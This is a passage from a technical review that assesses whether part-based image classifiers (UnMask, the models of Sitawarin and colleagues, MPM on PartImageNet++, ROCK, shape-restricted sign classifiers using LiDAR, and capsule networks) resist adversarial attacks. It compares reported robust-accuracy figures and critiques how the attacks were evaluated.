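2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that one.

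The search always finds an image, because the system accepts the original photograph, which is within 4/255 of the attacked image. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original photograph. The system doesn't mislabel any image within that distance, so the label must be "bicycle".

This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long, but it needs no more training data than the original system. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers currently seem limited more by data than by computing power, so a claim of robust detection at ε should surprise us about as much as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a similarly impractical detector robust at ε.

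Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy at an l2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Later attacks completely broke many of the 14 detectors. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, as Freitas and colleagues did with UnMask.

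UnMask wasn't among the 14, but Tramèr's method applies to it too. He bounds the error of such a system by adding the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier mistakes. For UnMask's best-known result, these are 9.66%, 3.25% and about 3%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 84% at an l2 distance of about 1.2. If this held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at half that distance, about 0.6. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 54% at 0.5, but it had to choose among a thousand classes and UnMask among only three, so the implied classifier is not obviously implausible.

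The proof shows that building a check that holds against every attack within ε is about as hard as building a classifier that is robust at half that distance. It doesn't show that a check on parts must fail. Defenders of part checks can reply that UnMask's detector had more data to learn from, because it was trained on part masks, which an ordinary classifier never sees. If a lack of data limits robustness, these masks might help, but only if the detector learns to find parts in a way that withstands attacks.

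### Training the part detector on attacked images

The defender's best response is to adversarially train the part detector. In the linear model, an attack needs a perturbation of size √k·m/g, where k is the number of orthogonal conditions. Doubling this size by adding parts takes four times as many orthogonal conditions. Adversarial training can raise m/g directly, and the required perturbation grows in proportion to it.

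Sitawarin and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. They trained networks to label every pixel with a part name or "background", and included attacked images (ε = 8/255) in the training. Most of the networks labelled more than 80% of pixels correctly on unattacked images and about 70% on attacked ones. The undefended segmentation networks that Xie and colleagues attacked lost nearly all their accuracy, although the two studies used different measures and attacks.

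The 70% probably overstates how well the parts survive. In Sitawarin and colleagues' system, a small second network works out the object's class from the map of parts, and the attacker tried to change that class. An attack aimed at the map itself might do more damage. The average also combines successful and failed attacks. A successful attack could give most of the object's pixels the wrong part name while leaving the outlines of the parts and the boundary with the background correct.

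These successful attacks show that an attacker can falsify the label and the parts together, even after adversarial training. The second network receives only the map of parts, so it outputs a wrong class only when the map indicates that class. A consistency check would therefore be unlikely to flag these attacks. They changed the names assigned to the parts but left the parts' outlines largely intact, and UnMask does not use outlines.

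## Are classifiers that work from parts harder to fool?

UnMask adds a check on parts to a classifier that need not use parts. Sitawarin and colleagues built the parts into the classifier. Their second network predicts the label from the map of parts alone, so an attacker who wants to change a bicycle's label has to change that map.

Without adversarial training, this design offers no protection against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Two versions trained normally on the Part-ImageNet dataset labelled 95.2% and 95.4% of unattacked images correctly, but 0% of attacked ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 0%. The useful comparison is therefore between adversarially trained networks with and without parts.

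### From pixels to parts to a label

Part-ImageNet has 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, grouped into 11 broader categories such as "quadruped" and "reptile". Each object comes with pixel masks for two to five parts.

The network that names the parts, called the segmenter, gives every pixel K + 1 scores, one for each of the K part names and one for background. Each part name belongs to a single class, so a quadruped's head and a bird's head have different names. A correct map of parts therefore identifies the class, and the second network can be tiny. The whole model has 26.7 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50, so its size can't explain much of any difference in robustness.

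Sitawarin and colleagues focus on two ways of summarising the map for the second network. The grid model converts the scores at each pixel into probabilities and averages them within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, which leaves 16 numbers per part. The probabilities at a pixel sum to 1, so an attacker can't make a few pixels outweigh all the others by giving them enormous scores.

The box model describes each part by a soft bounding box. Let m(h, w) be the probability that the pixel in row h and column w belongs to a wheel. The share of the wheel that lies in column w is

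p(w) = (sum of m over column w) / (sum of m over the whole picture)

and the box has a horizontal centre and width of

centre = Σ w · p(w)

width = √( Σ p(w) · (w − centre)² )

The same calculation over rows gives a vertical centre and a height. The fifth number is the average wheel score over the pixels that probably belong to the object rather than the background.

Suppose a bicycle has two wheels, each 60 pixels across, centred on columns 60 and 160. Both are named "wheel", so they share one box. Its centre is column 110, between the wheels, and its width is √(50² + 15²), or about 52. The second network can still learn that a wide "wheel" box is typical of a bicycle seen from the side, but it doesn't receive the position of either wheel.

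The boxes are soft because every pixel counts in proportion to its probability, with no cut-off. This lets gradients pass from the label back to the pixels, which adversarial training requires, but it also lets an attacker use PGD at full strength. To check that nothing hidden was weakening the attacks, the researchers raised ε to 32/255, and robust accuracy fell to 1.1% for the grid model and 1.7% for the box model.

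The training loss combines mistakes about the class with mistakes about the parts:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

Here L_parts is the cross-entropy averaged over the pixels, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. During adversarial training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases L_class, and the training program then computes both terms on the attacked image. The segmenter thus learns to identify parts correctly in images perturbed to change the label.

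### How much robustness at what clean accuracy?

After adversarial training, the part-based box model reached 86.5% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 74.7% and 37.7%. The box model was therefore 11.8 points more accurate on clean images but only 1.5 points more accurate under attack. Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 8.9 points for the box model.

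The robust accuracies are similar partly because Sitawarin and colleagues tried several values of c and chose to report a part model about as robust as the ResNet-50. This choice probably doesn't hide a large gain, since the highest robust accuracy they list for a ResNet-50-based part model trained on the same images is 40.0%.

A fairer test of robustness holds clean accuracy fixed. For this they used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between the two. For an ordinary classifier its loss is

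L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term measures errors on the original image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original, and δ is the permitted perturbation that makes it largest. If the network gives the original photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "bicycle" and 0.1 for "bird", but gives the attacked one 0.5 for each, then

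KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Only the first term uses the correct label. The second term penalizes changes in the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and a larger β gives stability more weight. For the part models, the researchers added the loss on parts, computed on the attacked image.

When they chose β to give a clean accuracy of about 90.7%, the ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 7.7% and the box model 24.1%. That is a large improvement, although more than three quarters of the attacked images still ended up with a wrong label. The grid model's results line up with those of the ResNet-50 at several levels of clean accuracy:

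| Clean accuracy (ResNet-50 / grid model) | Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, grid model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% / 90.9% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 12.1 |
| 89.6% / 89.6% | 13.0% | 30.6% | 17.6 |
| 88.7% / 88.7% | 18.2% | 33.0% | 14.8 |
| 85.4% / 85.3% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 9.7 |
| 83.4% / 83.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 6.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues write that their part models gain more than 10 points of robust accuracy at any given clean accuracy, but their figures don't support this at lower clean accuracies. The gain is largest near 90% clean accuracy and shrinks as clean accuracy falls. When each design uses the setting that gives it the highest robust accuracy, the gain is about 2 points.

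The researchers found similar gains on two other datasets. The Cityscapes street scenes had only two classes, "human" and "vehicle". At a clean accuracy of about 97%, the box model raised robust accuracy there from 52.5% to 63.0%. On PASCAL-Part, robust accuracy rose from 12.6% to 29.5%, and clean accuracy rose by 8.3 points.

### What the part labels change

The part models differ from a ResNet-50 in their structure and their training labels. To separate the two effects, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same structure without part labels by removing L_parts from the loss. They also tried labels that are easier to produce. The table gives results for the grid model on Part-ImageNet, all with PGD training.

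| Model and labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class only | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Grid model, class only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Grid model, class and whole-object masks | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Grid model, class and boxes around parts | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Grid model, class and part masks | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The small gain in robust accuracy came from the structure. Part masks then raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points but did not improve robustness. In the box model, part labels similarly raised clean accuracy from 78.1% to 86.5%, while robust accuracy fell from 39.9% to 39.2%.

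Most of the gain in clean accuracy didn't require parts either. Masks that separate the whole object from the background provided 6.6 of the 8.7 points. Dividing the object into a head, body and tail added about 2 more.

In another version, the two-headed model, the segmenter and the classifier share most of their layers, but the classifier does not receive the map of parts. This model still reached 85.7% clean and 39.4% robust accuracy, practically the same as the grid model. So the part labels seem to help by improving the features that the network learns, whether or not it uses named parts to choose the label.

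The positions of the parts also mattered little. Sitawarin and colleagues shrank the 4 by 4 grid to a single cell, which leaves only the average amount of each part in the picture, and both accuracies stayed the same (83.9% and 39.9% at the settings used for this test). They argue elsewhere that spatial information is important, because a simpler model that averages class scores over all pixels did 1 to 2 points worse. The single-cell result suggests that the simpler model did worse for some other reason.

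The researchers expected that giving the small network the original image along with the map would let attackers bypass the segmenter. With the image added, robust accuracy stayed between 37.7% and 39.5%, close to its level without the image. Clean accuracy fell more, from 85.6% to between 72.7% and 82.6%. Keeping the image from the small network was a good decision, but these results give little support to the security argument for it.

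The gains under TRADES are still real, because a defender can trade clean accuracy for robustness. As the ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls from 85.7% to 74.7%, its robust accuracy rises from 27.1% to 37.7%, roughly one point gained for each point lost. At that rate, the 8 or 9 points of clean accuracy from part labels could be traded for about as many points of robust accuracy. The researchers didn't repeat the label comparison with TRADES, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that much of the gain at equal clean accuracy comes from the labels.

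### Wrong names inside the right outlines

Successful attacks change the part labels of most of an object's pixels but leave the outlines intact, judging by the box model's maps for ten randomly chosen test images, which Sitawarin and colleagues show before and after attack. The new labels belong to the wrong class, so a quadruped's head, body, feet and tail might be labeled as a reptile's, each in its original place.

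One possible explanation is the perturbation budget. At ε = 8/255, a bold outline keeps most of its contrast, but the attacker can alter faint texture, and telling a quadruped's head from a reptile's may depend more on that texture.

But the attacker had no reason to move the outlines. PGD raised the loss on the class, and changing the parts' names is enough to change the class. The single-cell experiment suggests that the small network in the grid model barely uses position, so moving a boundary would probably help the attacker little. The pictures therefore show only that outlines stay intact under attacks that don't target them, much as UnMask's detector withstood attacks on a separate classifier.

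Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that their models are more robust because these shapes are robust. They point to a test on images repainted with other textures, where normally trained part models were 4 to 5 points more accurate than a ResNet-50. The label experiment fits this explanation poorly. The box model trained without part labels had no masks to teach it the outlines of heads and tails, yet its robust accuracy was slightly higher. The outline finding also rests on visual inspection of examples. It would be much more convincing to measure how often the outlines survive, especially when the attacker tries to move them.

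### Attacks on the map of parts

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the segmenter, mainly to see whether this would change more class labels. In the simplest version, they used PGD to increase a weighted sum of the class loss and the part loss, the kind of joint objective an attacker would use against UnMask. The grid model's accuracy was 45.4% with all the weight on the class loss, 50.4% with equal weights and 57.5% with 90% of the weight on the part loss. An attacker who uses some of the perturbation budget to change the part labels of pixels that hardly affect the class has less left for the pixels that do.

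A two-stage version of the attack first pushes the segmenter toward a false map, such as one chosen at random from another class, and then uses the result as the starting point for PGD on the label. After five attempts per image, the best variant left the grid model with 44.0% accuracy and the box model with 43.3%, slightly below their 45.4% and 45.7% under plain PGD. AutoAttack, which doesn't target parts, lowered accuracy further, to 39.4% and 39.2%.

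Finally, they attacked the segmenter alone and measured the share of pixels with the correct part name, along with the share of images that still had the correct label:

| Model | Training | Correct pixels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model | Normal | 9.6% | 34.9% |
| Box model | Normal | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Grid model | Adversarial | 62.6% | 60.9% |
| Box model | Adversarial | 65.5% | 64.4% |

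Adversarial training makes the map of parts far harder to corrupt. Attacking the label left about 70% of the map's pixels correct, and attacking the parts directly did only somewhat more damage.

The part scores in the bottom rows are shares of pixels, possibly including background pixels that are easy to get right, while the label score is a share of images. The bottom rows therefore don't prove that parts are harder to change than labels, even though PGD aimed at the label left only about 45% of images correct. An attacker could produce the same pixel score by renaming every part of the object in a third of the images or by renaming a third of the pixels in every image.

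In the normally trained models, attacks on the part map left fewer than a tenth of the pixels correct, yet about a third of the images kept their labels. A wrong map can still lead to the right class, for example if some of the wrong names belong to other parts of the same animal. Attacks on the label reduced the same models' accuracy to 0%. Even when a classifier uses only parts, damaging the parts and changing the label are separate goals, and attackers do best when they directly target the one they want.

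### Part labels for all of ImageNet

The gains on Part-ImageNet come from experiments with about 20,000 training images and 11 broad classes. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tried the idea on the full ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes. Their extended version, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), repeats the robustness results and adds experiments on segmentation and on learning from few examples.

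To decide what counts as a part, they first looked up each class in Wikidata, an open database of facts, which lists a handle, a striker and a hammerhead for a hammer. Where Wikidata gave no clear answer, they asked volunteers. Some objects could not be divided, so a flatworm has only one part. Fifty people spent about 8,000 hours on the annotations. The collection has 100 images per class and 406,364 part masks, but 46% of the images have only one or two masks.

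That left more than a million training images without part labels. Li and colleagues trained a Mask R-CNN on the annotated images and used it to label the rest, allowing only parts that belonged to each image's known class. In a picture of a cat, for example, a region could be labeled as a cat's head but not as a bird's.

Their classifier, MPM, uses parts only during training. It is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers attached at three depths, where the network represents the picture as grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. The extra layers predict the part at each cell, and their errors are added to the usual loss:

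L = L_class + λ · L_parts

with λ = 1. Further links pass information from the deeper grids back to the finer ones. After training, the researchers remove all the extra layers, and an ordinary ResNet-50 remains. It outputs no parts, so it can't support a consistency check. Any benefit has to lie in the features that the part labels helped to form.

Li and colleagues adversarially trained MPM and a ResNet-50 without part labels in the same way, at ε = 4/255, and tested both with AutoAttack on 10,000 images:

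| Attack | No part labels | MPM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| l∞, ε = 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| l1 (sum of all absolute changes), ε = 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| l2, ε = 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3% | 20.8% |

MPM is ahead in every row, most clearly under the l2 attack, which wasn't used to train either network. The gain at the standard budget is only 1 point, and a single score near 39% on 10,000 test images has a margin of error of about ±1 point. The comparison is more precise if both networks were tested on the same images, but the margin doesn't cover differences between training runs. In a smaller experiment with a ResNeXt-50 and 200 classes, robust accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 48.0% to 48.9%, which makes a fluke less likely.

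The gain also depends heavily on how the part labels enter the training. Li and colleagues removed pieces of their method one at a time:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Part labels at the deepest level only | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Part labels at the two deepest levels | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, without links between them | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
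| MPM with hand-made part labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

All four reduced versions were less robust than the network trained without part labels, so adding part labels to adversarial training does not reliably improve robustness. The researchers guess that the hand-made labels failed because the network overfitted to the few images that had them.

Masks of whole objects did not fully replace part masks this time. Under the l∞ attack at ε = 4/255, they gave a robust accuracy of 37.3%, below both MPM and the network without masks. Under the l2 attack, they reached 23.6% and provided 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained. Dividing objects into parts may therefore have a small effect of its own, mainly under the l∞ attack.

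Adversarial training also accounts for most of MPM's gain in resemblance to human vision. Li and colleagues compared the networks' mistakes on distorted images with people's, using a score that is 0 when the mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. Adversarial training alone raised the score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it to 0.261.

### Why the gain shrinks on ImageNet

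Li and colleagues also trained a two-stage model of the kind that Sitawarin and colleagues designed, which allows a direct comparison with Part-ImageNet. On ImageNet, it scored 67.3% on clean images and 38.7% at ε = 4/255, only 0.2 and 0.6 points above the ResNet-50. On Part-ImageNet, the grid model's advantages were 10.9 and 1.7 points. The two-stage model also needed 60.9 million weights on ImageNet because it has to output scores for more than 3,000 part names.

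The most obvious explanation is that extra labels matter less when there are plenty of images. Sitawarin and colleagues partly tested this by doubling their training set to 40,000 images. The ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.9%, a larger gain than any set of part labels had produced. But the part model improved too, to 87.1% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy, and kept a lead of more than 9 points on clean images. If the number of images explains the difference, the lead must shrink somewhere between 40,000 and 1.3 million images.

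The classes may also matter. Part labels that separate a quadruped's body from a bird's help a good deal in choosing among 11 broad classes, but they may be less useful for telling apart two dog breeds whose parts look much the same. The budgets and training methods also differed, so the results can't settle which explanation is right.

Li and colleagues report that MPM has a robust accuracy of 43.7% at ε = 8/255, against 39.4% for the older part model, when both choose among the 11 Part-ImageNet classes. They warn against comparing the two directly, because MPM was trained on far more images. For the same reason, MPM's advantage over ROCK, another classifier built from parts, is weak evidence that MPM's design is better.

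### Parts compared with larger networks

Li and colleagues found MPM more robust than the five earlier published ResNet-50 networks they tested, the best of which had a robust accuracy of 36.6%. Their improved training method accounts for 1.5 percentage points of MPM's lead over that network, and the part labels account for 1.0.

Networks of other designs are far more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives AutoAttack results for four strong ImageNet classifiers at the same budget:

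| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with MPM | 25.6 | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The last four rows come from a random sample of 1,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a margin of about ±3 points. The gap of 23 points between MPM and Swin-L is much too large for that to matter. *VanillaBench*, which covers 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench up to 2024, gives an average of 46.7% and a maximum of about 64%. (On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its most robust model scores 75.3%, slightly above the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached.)

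Swin-L has nearly eight times as many weights as MPM, but it also has a different architecture and a much longer training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either parts or size. Part labels could in principle be added to such a network, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that they helped with two other networks of about ResNet-50's size. But neither they nor Li and colleagues tested part labels on a classifier anywhere near as robust as Swin-L. A defender choosing a classifier today would gain far more robustness from a larger network than from a ResNet-50 trained on parts.

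## Does the arrangement of parts limit the attacker?

UnMask ignores the arrangement of parts, and BagNets and the grid model of Sitawarin and colleagues both perform fairly well without it. An attacker facing such a system has little need to put the false parts in the right places. If the system also checked that a bird's wings join its body, or that a bird fits the scene around it, the attacker would have to meet more conditions with the same perturbation.

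How much the arrangement of parts limits the attacker depends on where the information about arrangement comes from. Perturbing an image doesn't change the rule that a bird's head joins its torso. But applying the rule requires a network to find the head and torso first, and the attacker can try to fool that network.

### Rules about which parts touch

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCK, a classifier built around such rules. The idea comes from recognition-by-components, a psychological theory that people divide an object into parts and recognise it by those parts and their spatial relations.

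ROCK's segmentation network divides the picture into a 28 by 28 grid of cells and gives each cell a probability for every part and for the background. ROCK then scores each class in turn. For "bird", for example, it ignores the parts of all other classes. It marks a cell as background if the background is at least as probable as all the bird parts combined, and otherwise assigns the cell to the most probable bird part. If a part appears in several separate patches, ROCK keeps only the largest. It links two parts if their patches together form one connected region.

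Each class has a short list of links that it should have. The confidence P of a link is the sum, over all the cells in its two parts, of the highest part probability in each cell. The score for the class is

S = Σ N · match · P / Σ N

where both sums run over the links on the list, "match" is 1 if the two parts are linked and 0 if not, and N is how often the link occurs in the training images. ROCK outputs the class with the highest score.

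A bird's list, for example, links the body to the head, wing, tail and foot. Suppose these links occur 900, 600, 500 and 500 times in training. In a new photograph, the network finds a body of 100 cells, a head of 20 and a wing of 40, all with a probability of 0.9. The tail is hidden, and a gap separates the foot from the body. The head link then has a confidence of 120 × 0.9 = 108 and the wing link 140 × 0.9 = 126, so the score is

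(900 × 108 + 600 × 126) / 2,500 ≈ 69

The rules capture only a little of the arrangement. They don't cover angles, relative sizes or what is above what, so a bird with its head attached to the wrong end of its body would get the same score. All four links also include the body, so an attacker who makes the network miss the body breaks all of them and reduces the score to 0.

Li and colleagues tested ROCK on 10 classes from PASCAL-Part and 125 from Part-ImageNet. The Part-ImageNet classes share eight lists of links between parts, so the links can't separate two breeds of dog. Using the links also depends on the network labeling the parts correctly.

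### ROCK under attack

The researchers first tested ROCK on perturbations computed against other networks. The table gives accuracy after a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 8. "Others" are the ordinary classifiers not used to compute the perturbations.

| Perturbations computed on | PASCAL-Part, others | PASCAL-Part, ROCK | Part-ImageNet, others | Part-ImageNet, ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% and 29.9% | 50.0% | 9.3% and 12.0% | 33.9% |
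| ResNeXt-101 | 22.5% and 32.6% | 46.1% | 12.4% and 18.6% | 31.8% |
| Modified ResNet-50, as used in ROCK | 11.1% and 13.6% | 29.5% | 13.4% and 17.0% | 21.5% |

ROCK did best in every row, but its results were much worse when the attacked classifier had the same architecture as ROCK's segmentation network. The attacker did not target parts or links in either case. As with UnMask, much of the apparent robustness seems to come from attacks transferring poorly between networks with different architectures.

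A white-box attack on ROCK is harder to design because PGD needs gradients and "match" has none. Most small changes to the pixels don't change whether two patches are connected, so "match" stays the same. When the last cell that joins the head to the body changes, the whole contribution of that link disappears at once.

Li and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks that avoid the linkage test. Four attack the map of parts, and the fifth attacks the score with "match" left out of the formula.

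| Attack | PASCAL-Part, ε = 1 | PASCAL-Part, ε = 2 | Part-ImageNet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward random part names | 29.0% | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Toward the part map of another image | 36.5% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Toward any wrong part names | 35.5% | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| Toward background everywhere | 33.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| On the score, without the linkage test | 28.2% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| *Best ordinary classifier, plain PGD* | *5.4%* | *0.0%* | *5.4%* |

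ROCK has fewer than half the weights of a ResNet-50 and is clearly more robust than the ordinary classifiers here. But the perturbation budgets are only an eighth or a quarter of the usual 8/255, and ROCK still loses most of its accuracy. A version of AutoAttack that used the gradients of the strongest of the five attacks lowered the three accuracy figures further, to 23.3%, 5.7% and 9.2%.

These numbers may also overstate ROCK's robustness because they are accuracies under whichever single attack was most effective overall. A white-box attacker can try all five attacks on each photograph and keep whichever works.

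With adversarial training, ROCK's lead over the best ordinary classifier depends on the training recipe. After standard adversarial training, ROCK scored 26.8% under AutoAttack at ε = 8 on PASCAL-Part, and the best ordinary classifier scored 25.5%. With a stronger recipe based on TRADES, the scores were 31.7% and 28.8%. The choice of attack made a larger difference than either gap. ROCK trained with the stronger recipe kept at least 42.7% accuracy under the four attacks on the map of parts but 32.6% under the attack on the score, so using only the first four would have overstated its robustness by ten points.

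### Do the links themselves help?

Li and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of parts limits the attacker by removing pieces of ROCK. The simplest version labels each cell with the name of a whole object. The next version uses part names instead and adds up their probabilities, without checking the links between parts.

| Version | PASCAL-Part, clean | PASCAL-Part, ε = 1 | Part-ImageNet, clean | Part-ImageNet, ε = 0.5 |
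|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, same architecture | 80.0% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Map of whole objects | 82.2% | 14.4% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| Map of parts, no links | 84.8% | 19.4% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| Map of parts and links, all weighted equally | 81.1% | 27.5% | 66.5% | 30.9% |
| ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

On PASCAL-Part, the links add 8.1 points of robust accuracy, more than the 5.0 points from dividing objects into parts. They also lower clean accuracy by 3.7 points. At face value, the gain in robust accuracy is the best evidence that arrangement limits the attacker.

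Unfortunately, the links enter at exactly the step where the score stops having usable slopes. PGD can follow the score of the version without links directly, but has to work around the linkage test in the version with them. Some or all of the 8.1 points could come from a weaker attack. In the 2026 paper on PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues themselves warn that ROCK's non-differentiable step could have led to an overestimate of its robustness. (The two teams share their first and corresponding authors, so this is not a rival's complaint.)

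Attacks that don't use gradients provide a partial check on whether the linkage test misled the white-box attacks. One of them, RayS, needs only the final label and searches for a perturbation by trial and error. After 5,000 search steps at ε = 2, it left ROCK with 46.1% accuracy on PASCAL-Part, whereas the white-box attacks left less than 11%. If the linkage test had badly misled the white-box attacks, RayS might have beaten them. A better white-box attack is still possible, because none of the five uses the gradient of a smoothed linkage test, which might lead an attacker to the few cells that join a head to a body.

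Another experiment suggests that the links needn't reflect human knowledge of birds. A program divided objects into regions without part labels, and a link was accepted if it appeared in 90% of a class's training images. On 45 classes at ε = 1, this version kept 19.6% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real parts and at most 8.0% for ordinary classifiers. It was less accurate on clean images, at 61.0% against 69.1%. A more informative control would keep the linkage test but give each class the wrong links. If robustness stayed the same, the test's benefit would not come from the arrangement of parts.

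### Shape as a limit on the label

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use structure to restrict which labels an attacker can produce. Their system first determines the shape of a road sign, then passes the image to a classifier that can only assign labels for signs of that shape. If the shape test withstands the attack, the attacker can only get an octagonal sign mislabeled as another octagonal sign.

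A group of n labels allows n(n − 1) targeted changes, since each label can change to any of the others. Ten labels in a single group allow 90. If shape divides them into groups of 1, 3 and 6, the number falls to

1 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 36

The label that is alone in its group is safe, and an attacker who wants a specific wrong label loses 54 of the 90 possible changes from one label to another. An attacker who will accept any wrong label is much less limited, because nine of the ten labels still share a group with at least one other. Speed-limit signs are all circular, so shape doesn't stop an attacker from changing one speed limit into another.

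The system is also only as robust as its weakest classifier. An attacker has to mislead both the classifier and the part detector to get past UnMask, but here misleading either the shape test or the second classifier is enough, because an image sent to the wrong group can't get the right label. If it takes a perturbation of 0.3 to fool the shape test and 0.8 to fool the second classifier, the attacker needs only 0.3. A fragile shape test would therefore make the system easier to attack than a single good classifier.

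The researchers tried the two-stage design on ordinary image collections, using a network's behaviour to group the labels. On CIFAR-10, the groups were living and non-living things. The first classifier picked the right group for 96.6% of clean images and 84.3% of attacked ones. The whole system reached 45.5% robust accuracy, compared with 38.8% for the researchers' own single classifier and 44.7% for a published one. On handwritten digits, the two-stage design lowered robust accuracy from 87.1% to 84.7%. Grouping labels doesn't reliably help when both classifiers use the same pixels.

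### A sensor that the attacker doesn't control

For road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues got each sign's shape from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to points on a surface. They spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling signs in recordings from a car in Karlsruhe, which gave them 3,138 photographs with matching LiDAR scans. A network trained on the scans identified the correct shape 98.0% of the time.

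Changing the pixels of the camera image doesn't affect the LiDAR scan. The researchers also put stickers on real signs and found that the measured distances didn't change. A sticker that makes the camera's classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign therefore leaves the sign's octagonal shape in the LiDAR data.

The network that reads the scans is not itself robust. When the researchers attacked its input directly, they succeeded in 89% to 98% of attempts for three of the four shapes tested, and in 32% for the fourth. They estimate that carrying out these attacks on a real sign would require moving parts of its surface by up to 1 to 3 centimetres. They consider such changes potentially visible and exclude them from their threat model, along with attacks that shine a laser at the scanner.

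So the protection comes mainly from the separate sensor. If the system had read the octagon from the camera image, the attacker would only have needed to fool another network. With LiDAR, the attacker needs a second kind of access, which is an obstacle for someone who can only alter an image file or stick something on a sign.

The gain inside each group is much smaller. The researchers measured it by randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and proves that no l2 perturbation below a certain size can change the majority label. With noise of standard deviation σ, this size is at least

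R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Removing labels of other shapes can remove the runner-up. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.6 for one speed limit, 0.3 for "stop" and 0.1 for another speed limit. R is then about 0.19. Without "stop", the remaining probabilities rescale to 0.86 and 0.14, and R rises to 0.53.

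In practice, the runner-up usually seems to have been another sign of the same shape. For circular signs, the average R rose only from 1.620 to 1.642 at σ = 0.5, and from 2.327 to 2.400 at σ = 1. The share of triangular signs with a correct, proven label rose more, from 20.4% to 32.8% at σ = 1. Over all signs, however, the researchers call the two systems comparable.

Adding the car's location increased R further for speed-limit signs, since a map can rule out some signs on a given road. Perturbing the image's pixels can't change the map or the LiDAR data.

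### Poses inside the network

Capsule networks were an attempt to build the arrangement of parts into the network. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector or matrix instead of a single number. This output represents whether something is present and its pose, which includes its position, size and orientation. Each part's capsule uses the part's pose to predict the pose of the whole object, and a procedure called routing strengthens the connections where these predictions agree. In principle, the network shouldn't detect a bicycle when two wheels and a frame are in impossible positions.

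Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) found in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* that the arrangement of parts did little to protect the label. Untargeted PGD with ε = 0.3 made their capsule network misclassify 99% of handwritten digits. They instead used the poses to check whether the label matches the image. A second network redraws the image from the pose of the winning class alone. If an attacked 4 is labelled "9", the network draws a 9, which should differ noticeably from the 4 in the input. The system flags the input if the l2 distance between the two images exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 5% of clean images are wrongly flagged.

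To see whether capsules were necessary, the researchers applied the same check to two convolutional networks of equal size. One reconstructs the image from a group of units reserved for the winning class, and the other from all the units in its last hidden layer. The table shows results for untargeted attacks on digits. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small l2 perturbation.

| Network | PGD, fooled | PGD, fooled without alarm | Carlini–Wagner, fooled | Carlini–Wagner, fooled without alarm |
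|---|---|---|---|---|
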